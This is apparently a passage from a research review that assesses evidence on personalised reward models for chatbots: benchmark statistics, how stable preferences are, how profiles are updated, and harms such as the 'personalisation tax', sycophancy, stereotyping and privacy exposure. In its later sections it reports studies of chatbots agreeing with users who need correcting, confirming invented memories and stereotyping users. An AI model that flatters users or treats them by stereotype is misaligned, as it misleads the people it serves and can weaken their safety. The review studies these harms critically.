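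The paper's abstract reports a 25% improvement over the best personalised technique on new users and topics, but the published accuracies don't match that figure. PLUS is 21 points ahead of the model given past choices, a relative gain of 29%. It is 8 points ahead of untrained summaries, a relative gain of 9%, but with only three runs this smaller difference could be due to chance. So most of the improvement comes from giving the reward model a summary instead of the raw choices. The experiment provides less evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes the summaries more robust.

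It is also a mild change of topic, because only the animals differ and every preference still takes the form "this animal rather than that one". A person who likes short answers about cooking may want long ones about a medical diagnosis, and nothing in their past choices would reveal this. PRISM's sixth conversations, where PLUS gained much less, are closer to that situation. There, Nam and colleagues assume that a user's preferences stay the same across topics. To make this more likely to hold, they prompt the summariser to ignore the topics of past conversations and describe the underlying preferences.

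### Moving SynthesizeMe's instructions to another dataset

Ryan and colleagues report that SynthesizeMe's persona-writing prompt, optimised only on PRISM, transfers well to Chatbot Arena. Only the prompt is carried over, and each Arena user's persona still comes from that user's own choices.

The prompt does not appear to work worse on Arena than on PRISM. With the prompt optimised for Llama 70B, personas alone raised the 3B judge's accuracy by 0.6 points on PRISM and 0.5 on Arena, and the 8B judge's by 2.2 and 5.5 points. But this is a weak test of transfer because the prompt brought little benefit on PRISM, and each Arena score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The paper doesn't include a prompt optimised on Arena, which would give a fairer comparison.

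The prompt's references to social justice and the environment don't seem to have influenced many of the Arena personas. When Ryan and colleagues clustered the personas, only eight fell under social and environmental concerns, compared with 93 under analytical depth.

### From Chatbot Arena to Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model on Arena data and tested them on Personalized RewardBench, whose users and questions come from LaMP-QA. Their main results use Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeat the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B in an appendix.

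| Method | Arts, 8B | Lifestyle, 8B | Society, 8B | Arts, 3B | Lifestyle, 3B | Society, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% | 54.1% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 63.0% |
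| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 61.6% |

At 8B, VPL and Group Preference Optimization (GPO) lead in two of the three subject areas by 4 to 10 points, more than the margin of about ±3. On PersonalRewardBench's Arena pairs, with the same base model, they trailed instead, with VPL scoring 55% and GPO 57% while the shared scalar model scored 68%. This reversal does not necessarily mean that user vectors transfer better to new data than models that are more accurate on data like their training data.

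The 3B results contradict this. With the smaller model, Bradley–Terry and SynthesizeMe lead everywhere, and VPL falls to between 54 and 57%. Bradley–Terry's accuracy on lifestyle questions changes by almost 14 points between the two base models, which is more than the difference between most methods. The small amount of training data may be partly responsible, since the Arena part of PersonalRewardBench has only 1,338 pairs. Skywork-Reward V2, a ready-made reward model also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 66.6%, 67.0% and 71.9% without training on this data. At their best, VPL and GPO are therefore about level with a general reward model on lifestyle and behind it on society.

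The test also provides little evidence about learning from a user's choices. It had one question per user and no past choices, so Ma and colleagues had to change the methods. VPL took a text description of the user as part of the prompt instead of encoding context pairs. For PAL, a small network predicted each user's weights from their five most recent posts. They removed SynthesizeMe's tested guesses and demonstrations, leaving a scalar model that could take a persona as an extra input. A language model wrote the Arena users' personas from their past questions, not from their votes.

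The runs in the table did not include even that persona, so personas do not explain SynthesizeMe's small lead over Bradley–Terry at 8B. When both 8B models received the persona, SynthesizeMe was 1.0 to 1.6 points behind.

### Six models in a row: P-GenRM on LaMP-QA

Zhang and colleagues also used LaMP-QA to test whether P-GenRM works for new users with little history. They trained it only on PersonalRewardBench and gave it three past interactions from each LaMP-QA user. They scored it by Spearman's rank correlation with a reference ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

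| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.524 |
| SynthesizeMe, 8B | 0.486 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.543 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

The paper presents this as a win for P-GenRM over Qwen3-235B, a model almost 30 times its size. However, each correlation compares two rankings of only six items. With d as the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings and n as the number of items, Spearman's coefficient is

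ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which for n = 6 is 1 − Σd²/35.

The differences always add up to zero, so the sum of their squares is always even. The coefficient can therefore change only in steps of 2/35, or about 0.057. Swapping two items that are adjacent in both rankings changes it by one step. P-GenRM is one step ahead of Qwen3-235B on lifestyle and society and one step behind on arts. Its average over the three subject areas is therefore higher by a third of a step, or 0.019.

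None of the correlations is clearly better than chance either. A random ordering of the six items would score 0.714 or higher about 7% of the time, and 0.600 or higher about 12% of the time.

The six items are total scores for six language models, not answers to one user's question. Zhang and colleagues had the six models answer the questions, and three strong models scored every answer against the user's rubric. They then added up each answering model's scores over a whole subject area and ranked the totals. A reward model can get this ranking right by favouring the models that write better answers in general, without using any information about users. Adding up the scores also removes most of the test's personalisation, since one user's unusual preference hardly affects a total over hundreds of questions.

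GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers and helped to grade them, and three Qwen models wrote answers and were among the reward models tested. If these models rate their own answers too highly, that would distort the rankings.

Zhang and colleagues could have run a much better test with the data from this experiment. The six scored answers to each question form up to 15 pairs, and the test would measure how often each reward model picks the answer in a pair that better fits the individual user's rubric. With hundreds of questions, the margin of error would be small. The comparison would also need a shared reward model, which is missing from the published results, and P-GenRM with another user's history in its prompt.

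### Do preferences last?

A profile can also become inaccurate because the user changes, though surveys suggest that what people say they want from a chatbot is fairly stable. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back after about 22 months and showed each person their own earlier description of how an AI should behave. Of 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences.

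This is encouraging for personas based on users' own statements, but it probably overstates how stable people's choices are, because agreeing with one's own words takes less effort than editing them and the statements are often broad. For example, someone who still wants an AI to be respectful and truthful may now prefer much shorter answers.

Actual choices look less stable. *DRACULA* (2026) studied which actions people want an AI research agent to take when it prepares a report for them, and asked the same people again five months later. It measured how well the new selections predicted the old ones using F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrongly predicted actions and equals 1 when the two sets are identical. People's new selections scored 0.672, and GPT-5, working from each user's history, scored 0.664.

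On average, GPT-5 predicted people's original choices about as well as their own later choices did. This doesn't rule out a better model, since GPT-5 had difficulty with some users whose choices were stable. For some users whose choices were not stable, it predicted the original choices better than the repeat test did. The researchers argue that the changes in people's choices aren't only noise, because a person's purpose and intended readers can shift between reports. A second test after a few days would help separate these shifts from ordinary inconsistency, though people might remember their first answers.

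People can also change their minds about the same answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a study of people using a language model over a longer period, participants often revised their ratings after acting on the model's answers, especially for accuracy and relevance. A reward model fitted to immediate choices learns users' first impressions, so it may predict their next choice correctly and still favour answers they will regret following. The study recommends follow-up questions tied to what happens afterwards, which would give a profile better but much scarcer evidence.

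None of these studies compares a reward model's accuracy for the same people before and after several months. Kirk and colleagues come closest, because their participants slightly preferred a personalised chatbot that used vectors fitted to ratings nearly two years old. They didn't test a version with fresh vectors, so the experiment can't show how much less effective the old ones had become. In 2025, Ryan and colleagues called for a large dataset of people who repeatedly use a chatbot and give feedback, which would allow this comparison.

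### Updating a profile

One way to keep up with a user's preferences is to leave the whole history in the prompt. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested how well chatbots follow a preference that a user expressed earlier, with context lengths from 2K to 142K tokens. Performance fell as the context grew. At the same length, it fell further when the researchers moved unrelated sessions between the preference and the new question. An old preference can therefore lose its influence because of intervening conversations, even if the user still holds it. A short profile avoids this problem, but the system then has to decide when to update it.

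*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes three possible responses to new evidence. A system can leave the stored description of the user as it is, keep the new observation separate, or revise the description. Suppose a profile records that a user likes short answers. If the user picks another short answer, the profile can stay unchanged. If they pick a long one while preparing a lecture, the system should treat that choice as specific to the task. If they pick long answers on many subjects for several weeks, the profile needs revising. But a single choice of a long answer looks the same in the last two cases.

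A rough calculation shows how much evidence is needed to revise a user's profile. Suppose the user used to pick the longer answer 20% of the time, a real change of taste would raise this to 80%, and there is a 2% chance that such a change has just happened. If the user then picks the longer answer once, that chance rises to about 8%. It reaches 25% after two such choices in a row, 57% after three and 84% after four. If all four come from the same conversation, however, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, so choices from separate conversations are more informative.

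A simpler approach is to give old choices less weight. Suppose a user has made 20 choices when their taste reverses. If every choice counts equally, the new taste needs more than 20 further choices to outweigh the old one. If each choice loses 10% of its weight every time the user makes another, six further choices are enough. But the estimate never becomes more precise than one from about 19 equally weighted choices, even if the user stays for years and their taste never changes. For a typical Chatbot Arena user with seven pairs, giving old choices less weight would do more harm than good.

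Frequent updates also require a steady supply of evidence, and people using a chatbot rarely compare two answers. Nam and colleagues therefore tested PLUS with past conversations that showed only the chosen answers. Accuracy with simulated users hardly changed, going from 69.4% to 68.3% on UF-P-2 and from 61.8% to 62.5% on UF-P-4. In ordinary use, however, the history also contains answers the user disliked, and the summariser would have to identify them from what the user wrote next.

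Adapting to the situation is a separate problem from tracking changes in preferences, because someone can consistently want one kind of answer in the car and another at home. The direct evidence that P-GenRM's personas adapt to the situation is two printed examples from one user. Researchers could test this with PRISM, an existing dataset in which people were asked to hold some conversations on any subject, some about values and some on controversial topics. They could take a user's context pairs from one type of conversation and the target pairs from another, then compare the accuracy with that obtained when both come from the same type. The difference would show how much accuracy depends on having seen the user in a similar situation.

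## What a personalised reward does to a model's behaviour

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model chooses between existing answers, but a chatbot's users get new answers that the reward model has helped to write or select. In the studies that have checked, higher pairwise accuracy seems only weakly connected to better answers. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't detect some harms. A chatbot that adapts to its user may agree too readily, fall back on stereotypes or become less safe, even if each adaptation helps to predict the user's choices.

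### From ranking answers to writing them

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested VPL, PReF, LoRe and other methods that represent users by numbers. They applied each reward model through reward-guided decoding, which influences an answer while the chatbot is writing it. At each step, the language model π proposes its most likely next tokens, and the system writes the token v with the highest value of

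log π(v | prompt, text so far) + λ r(v | prompt, text so far, user),

where λ sets the strength of the reward. Suppose "great" has a log-probability of −1.0 and a reward of 0.2, while "solid" has −1.5 and 1.0. With λ = 1, the totals are −0.8 and −0.5, so the system writes "solid", although the language model alone would have written "great".

This requires the reward model to score unfinished answers, but most reward models learn only from complete ones. To measure how much accuracy remains, Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy, the share of target pairs in which the combined score, summed over all tokens, is higher for the answer the user preferred. The table gives Reddit TL;DR results for the 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the largest they used on that dataset.

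| What scores the summaries | Accuracy of the reward model alone | Policy accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Shared reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF, adapted to score single answers | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model with no reward | | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy, but the other four did worse than the language model with no reward. Part of this drop may come from how the paper defines the scores. The combined score is a sum over tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower, while the language model's own score is an average. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a 40-token summary scores about 10 points lower than a 30-token one before the reward is added.

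Rezk and colleagues compared the two rankings of methods using Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. A value of 0.31 means that in about 65% of method pairs, the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy. But each dataset had only eight methods, and unrelated rankings of eight methods would often give values anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so the true relationship could be moderately strong or absent.

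The PRISM results are especially uncertain because they use one test pair from each of 139 users. The shared reward model's accuracy was 77.9% on those pairs but 64.5% on all the test pairs. Rezk and colleagues describe a "complete ranking inversion", in which VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite a much less accurate reward model. But the shared model was slightly ahead of VPL with the two larger language models, and all of these differences are within the margin of error.

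The same researchers also tested personalised writing with their Pref-LaMP dataset, in which a language model writes titles for the abstracts of research papers. They compared each title with the author's own using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the unguided titles scored 45.5 and the best reward-guided ones 46.0. Putting some of the author's past preferences in the prompt raised the score to 47.4, or 48.9 if a search program picked the most relevant ones. Past preferences helped smaller models less. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the best reward-guided titles scored about 1.5 points higher than those written with retrieved preferences.

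Reward accuracy made hardly any difference to the titles. Titles generated with a shared reward model (85.0% accuracy) and with LoRe (65.6%) both scored 46.0. Scores were also almost identical at every other model size, which suggests that this way of applying the reward changed few words whichever model supplied it. If so, we can't tell from this experiment whether accuracy would matter if the reward had a stronger effect. Accuracy also has little to do with personal taste here, because the rejected title in each pair belongs to a similar paper, and a shared model can often find the right title by matching it to the abstract.

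Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples over personalised reward models for language models of 3 billion parameters or more. This advice is sensible for writing titles, since an author's earlier titles show what the next one might look like. The advice may not extend to written personas, which the study didn't test. PRISM's returning participants chose a Llama model less often when its prompt contained a description of them.

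The study also shows that a reward model's own scores can overstate how well it works. The researchers had each reward model compare the titles it had guided with unguided ones. GenARM, a shared model designed to score single tokens, rated the guided titles higher 99.8% of the time at 7 billion parameters, although they were slightly less like the authors' titles than the unguided ones were. The win rates reported for PLUS and for FSPO's synthetic users are less circular because a separate model judged the outputs, but they still depend on a model's estimate of what a user would like.

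### Does a benchmark score predict better answers?

Best-of-N sampling and PPO avoid the problem of unfinished answers because the reward model scores only complete ones. Ma and colleagues used both to test whether a reward model's accuracy on Personalized RewardBench predicts the quality of a policy's answers. Each of six ready-made scalar reward models picked the best of 16 drafts from a small policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and then served as the reward for training it with PPO. A larger Qwen model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against each user's rubric. The figures below are averages over the three subject areas.

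| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (original policy) | | 0.136 | 0.136 |

Ma and colleagues compare the ranking of reward models on their benchmark with the ranking of the answers those models lead to. The Spearman correlation between the two is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For PersonalRewardBench, it is 0.09 with best-of-16, and with PPO it is 0.03 for the Chatbot Arena part and 0.14 for the PRISM part. They conclude that accuracy on their own benchmark is "a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy".

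The data don't support this. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A random ordering would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about 25% of the time, and at least 0.26 about 33% of the time. The result also depends heavily on InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but produced the second-best answers under both methods. Without it, the correlation for best-of-16 would be 0.7, which still wouldn't be significant with five models.

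Ma and colleagues reply that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs and has a margin of error of only about 3 points. Each model's accuracy is therefore fairly certain, but we still can't tell whether a seventh or eighth reward model would follow the same pattern. They also report a score of 0.92 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. With their formula, any ranking of these six models that puts the best one first scores at least 0.90. The 0.92 therefore shows little more than that the benchmark ranked the best model first, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

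The comparison with PersonalRewardBench also favours the new benchmark, because the answers responded to the new benchmark's questions and the judge used its rubrics. The reward models had no information about the users, so the experiment can't show whether better personalisation leads to better answers.

In the PPO experiments, two of the six reward models left the policy with lower scores than before training. Training with Skywork V2 8B raised the policy's score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered it on society questions from 0.14 to 0.02. Ma and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the original policy to zero, so nothing limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

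### Policies trained with P-GenRM

Seo and Lee report that P-CHECK improves personalised answers as well as reward accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also found an improvement when they trained chatbots with P-GenRM. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Chatbot Arena part of PersonalRewardBench in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning with GRPO, using scores from P-GenRM. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate scoring during training, and here the model learned from pairs of answers in which P-GenRM had labelled the better one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated how well each answer suited the user, from 1 to 5.

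| Policy | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, untrained | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO with P-GenRM | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO with P-GenRM | 3.35 |

All three judges rated the trained 8B models clearly above the untrained one, by about 0.4 points on average. Their lead over Qwen2.5 72B is less convincing. For the DPO model, it comes almost entirely from Gemini's ratings, since GPT-4o's ratings of the two models differ by only 0.01. Zhang and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals that don't overlap, but calculated them from five repeats of the evaluation, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from having few users and from training each policy once.

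It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to personalisation, because any sensible reward model might have improved an 8B policy on Arena questions. Training a second policy with a shared reward model would show what P-GenRM adds, but the published comparison includes only untrained models. No users rated the answers. The result does show that a policy can learn from P-GenRM without collapsing, which matters given the PPO results above.

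### The personalisation tax

Training a reward model on one person's taste can make it worse at judging things that matter to everyone. Dong and colleagues call this the personalisation tax. They compared eight methods on three datasets: the choices of five Reddit TL;DR annotators, a version of PersonalLLM with eight simulated users, and P-SOUPS. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style, and disagree on almost every pair of responses.

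The methods differed by up to 36% in accuracy when users strongly disagreed. A model that learns both a vector for each user and preferences common to all users did best on all three datasets. A separate reward model for each user came second, up to 6% behind. An LLM judge given three retrieved examples did worst, with accuracy close to chance, perhaps because it had only 7 billion parameters.

To measure how much general ability a reward model loses when it is personalised, Dong and colleagues took one that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on one user's choices, and retested it on RewardBench, a public test of general reward models. Its scores hardly changed after training on the TL;DR dataset. After training on the PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS datasets, it predicted the user's choices much better, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%.

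Some of this loss may be ordinary forgetting, since fine-tuning on any narrow dataset can weaken abilities the dataset doesn't exercise. The two datasets that caused the loss are synthetic, and the users in P-SOUPS disagree far more often than we would expect real people to. Dong and colleagues measured the tax on reward models, so we don't know how much less safe a chatbot trained with them would be. A method that keeps the shared model fixed and adds a persona to its prompt shouldn't cause forgetting, though the persona could still change the model's verdicts.

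The same flexibility that causes this loss also helps users with unusual tastes. The shared model failed for the PersonalLLM user who usually disagreed with the majority. A separate reward model learned that user's preferences well, while the model with a learned vector only partly succeeded. A reward model that can depart from the majority on style can also depart from it on safety, unless it is trained to treat the two differently.

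Rubrics with personal weights carry a similar risk, even without fine-tuning for each user. In the two P-GenRM rubrics that Zhang and colleagues print, safety has a weight of 5 out of 100. An answer that scores 1 for safety instead of 10 loses 0.45 points. Scoring 1.5 grades higher on helpfulness, which has a weight of 30, makes up the loss.

### Agreement and flattery

People generally like to hear that they are right, so a chatbot that adapts to its user may become sycophantic, agreeing when it should correct or challenge the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this with 3,298 messages, each designed to get a chatbot to agree with a particular synthetic persona. They counted agreement as a fault only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification. The language model that graded the answers matched the majority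 of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

Putting the matching user profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 chatbots. A past conversation with a different persona also increased it, while a long, neutral analysis lowered it slightly. So prompt length doesn't explain the effect, and the personal details don't have to belong to the user.

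*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that a profile makes a chatbot more agreeable whatever the profile contains. Only 5.5% of its cases of sycophancy were specific to certain profiles, meaning that the question produced sycophancy with at most a quarter of the personas. Most of the other cases occurred with most personas. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement too, but they had no such effect on Llama 4 Scout, and neither did the user's context on GPT-5.1.

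Chatbots with stored memories can also confirm events that never happened. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this by asking chatbots about plausible but invented memories. It also tests whether they accept factual errors related to the user's profile and exaggerated claims about the user's values.

In all these experiments, the personal information was in the chatbot's prompt. A personalised reward could also encourage flattery through the choices it learns from. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three public preference datasets for how much they agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, and the two answers tied in the rest. The gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and much smaller in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

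The researchers call this preference weak and note that much of the agreement was appropriate, but training can amplify a weak preference. Excluding ties, Arena users chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If two answers differed only in this respect, a Bradley–Terry model would score the agreeable one higher by ln(28.4/19.8) ≈ 0.36. Under the usual RLHF objective with β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^3.6, or about 37. A policy that started out writing both answers equally often would end up writing the agreeable one 97% of the time.

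Much of the evidence for personalised reward models comes from Arena, where the preference for agreement is strongest in some of the cases that matter most. In Arena, when a user made an invalid claim about morals or other people, the preferred answer was 23 percentage points more likely to be the agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the preferred answer was 2 points less likely to be the agreeable one.

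Better prediction doesn't solve this problem. If a user usually picks the answer that flatters them, a personalised reward model becomes more accurate by rewarding flattery. A shared model that doesn't account for this habit predicts that user's choices less accurately.

Rubrics may add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM judge turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on its scores. Inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher than with rubrics that played down the same values. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. But many users ask for something close to supportiveness. One PRISM participant, for example, wanted the AI to be "kind and respectful", and a rubric based on that request could easily penalise a necessary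 correction.

### Stereotypes

A profile can also lead a model to treat a user as a typical member of a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave seven language models demographic profiles and measured how well the models' answers matched people's values. The profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven, by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all five, the gain came entirely from making the answers more alike. A model can therefore become more accurate on average while getting worse at telling individuals apart.

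Adding information to a profile doesn't always reduce stereotyping. In a preliminary test with GPT-5.1, adding values taken from the World Values Survey to a demographic profile raised the paper's measure of uniformity from 81% to 93%. Real conversations from PRISM partly reduced the stereotyping, most where it had been worst. These results favour profiles based on what a user has written or chosen over profiles based on demographics.

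However, a model may also read stereotypes into conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied what language models infer about users who never mention their demographics. In one example, a man talks about designing clothes, and Gemma 2 9B assumes he is a woman. For some groups, these inferences persisted even when users said at the start that they belonged to a different group. A language model that writes personas from past conversations could make the same mistake, and every later judgement would then depend on that mistake.

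These errors may affect some users more than others. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, with and without a user profile in memory. Scores changed significantly for 11 of them, usually for the worse, and the models changed their answers more often for disadvantaged users. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking, so any change due to the profile indicated bias.

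The size of such effects can depend on how researchers convey who the user is. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six kinds of cue, including names and explicit statements, across seven models. The cues generally had similar effects, but they differed enough to change some conclusions about bias. A result from a profile that states the user's group may not hold for one that only hints at it.

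### Limits, editable profiles and private data

The simplest protection against unsafe answers is to keep safety out of the personal score. In best-of-N sampling, a shared check could first reject unsafe or false drafts, and the personalised reward would then rank only the remaining ones:

y* = argmax r(x, y | user), among drafts with s(x, y) ≥ τ,

where s is the shared check's score and τ is a limit that no profile can change. Unlike a safety weight of 5%, this doesn't allow an answer to make up for danger with helpfulness. It also fits the view of Li and colleagues that uniform preferences are a reasonable assumption for safety and factuality but not for style.

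A limit still depends on how good the check is. If 5% of drafts are unsafe and the check misses one in ten of those, there is an 8% chance that at least one unsafe draft in a set of 16 gets through. A personalised reward that favours such answers will then select it. Flattery is harder to screen out than unsafe content, because the same words of agreement can be right for one claim and wrong for another. A useful check would have to judge the claim first, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader does. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests that advice should take account of how users see themselves but still offer constructive guidance, and that political answers should acknowledge a user's views and introduce others.

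Letting users read and edit their profiles works better against stereotypes than against flattery. Someone whose profile wrongly assumes they are religious can delete the line. But inferences persisted in *Reading Between the Prompts*, which suggests that correcting the text may not change how the model treats the user, so developers would need to check that edits affect the answers. Users are less likely to remove something that makes a chatbot flatter them. And if almost any profile makes a chatbot more agreeable, editing the details won't help, though switching the profile off might.

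Developers can look for unequal treatment before release. *The Personalization Trap* recommends testing whether a memory format lowers accuracy for some groups on tasks where the user's identity shouldn't matter. Developers could test a reward model the same way, by attaching different profiles to questions with one correct answer and checking that the correct answer always scores highest.

Protecting privacy requires other measures, because even an accurate and harmless profile can reveal a person's religion, health or politics. Written personas are especially exposed because anyone who obtains one can read it, and a developer using another company's commercial model has to send that company the persona with each request. P-GenRM's borrowed rubrics also put one user's past choices into the prompt used to score answers for another user.

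Koo and colleagues reduce this exposure through federated learning. Each user's device uses that user's choices to train a small preference model on top of a frozen language model, and a server combines the trained parts from many devices. The choices never leave the device. However, the server receives a summary of each user's vector, which it uses to group similar users, and other devices use these summaries to make their own estimates more stable. The server also trains the final chatbot to respond to the vectors. The system therefore still shares a description of each user's taste, and a vector that predicts someone's choices well must contain some of the information in those choices.

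Keeping data on the device also doesn't make the preferences safe to follow. Koo and colleagues tested their method on HH-RLHF, where some simulated users prefer helpful answers and others prefer harmless ones, and they present the ability to switch between the two as a success. A fixed safety limit would still let users choose how cautious a chatbot is, but only among answers that meet the limit.
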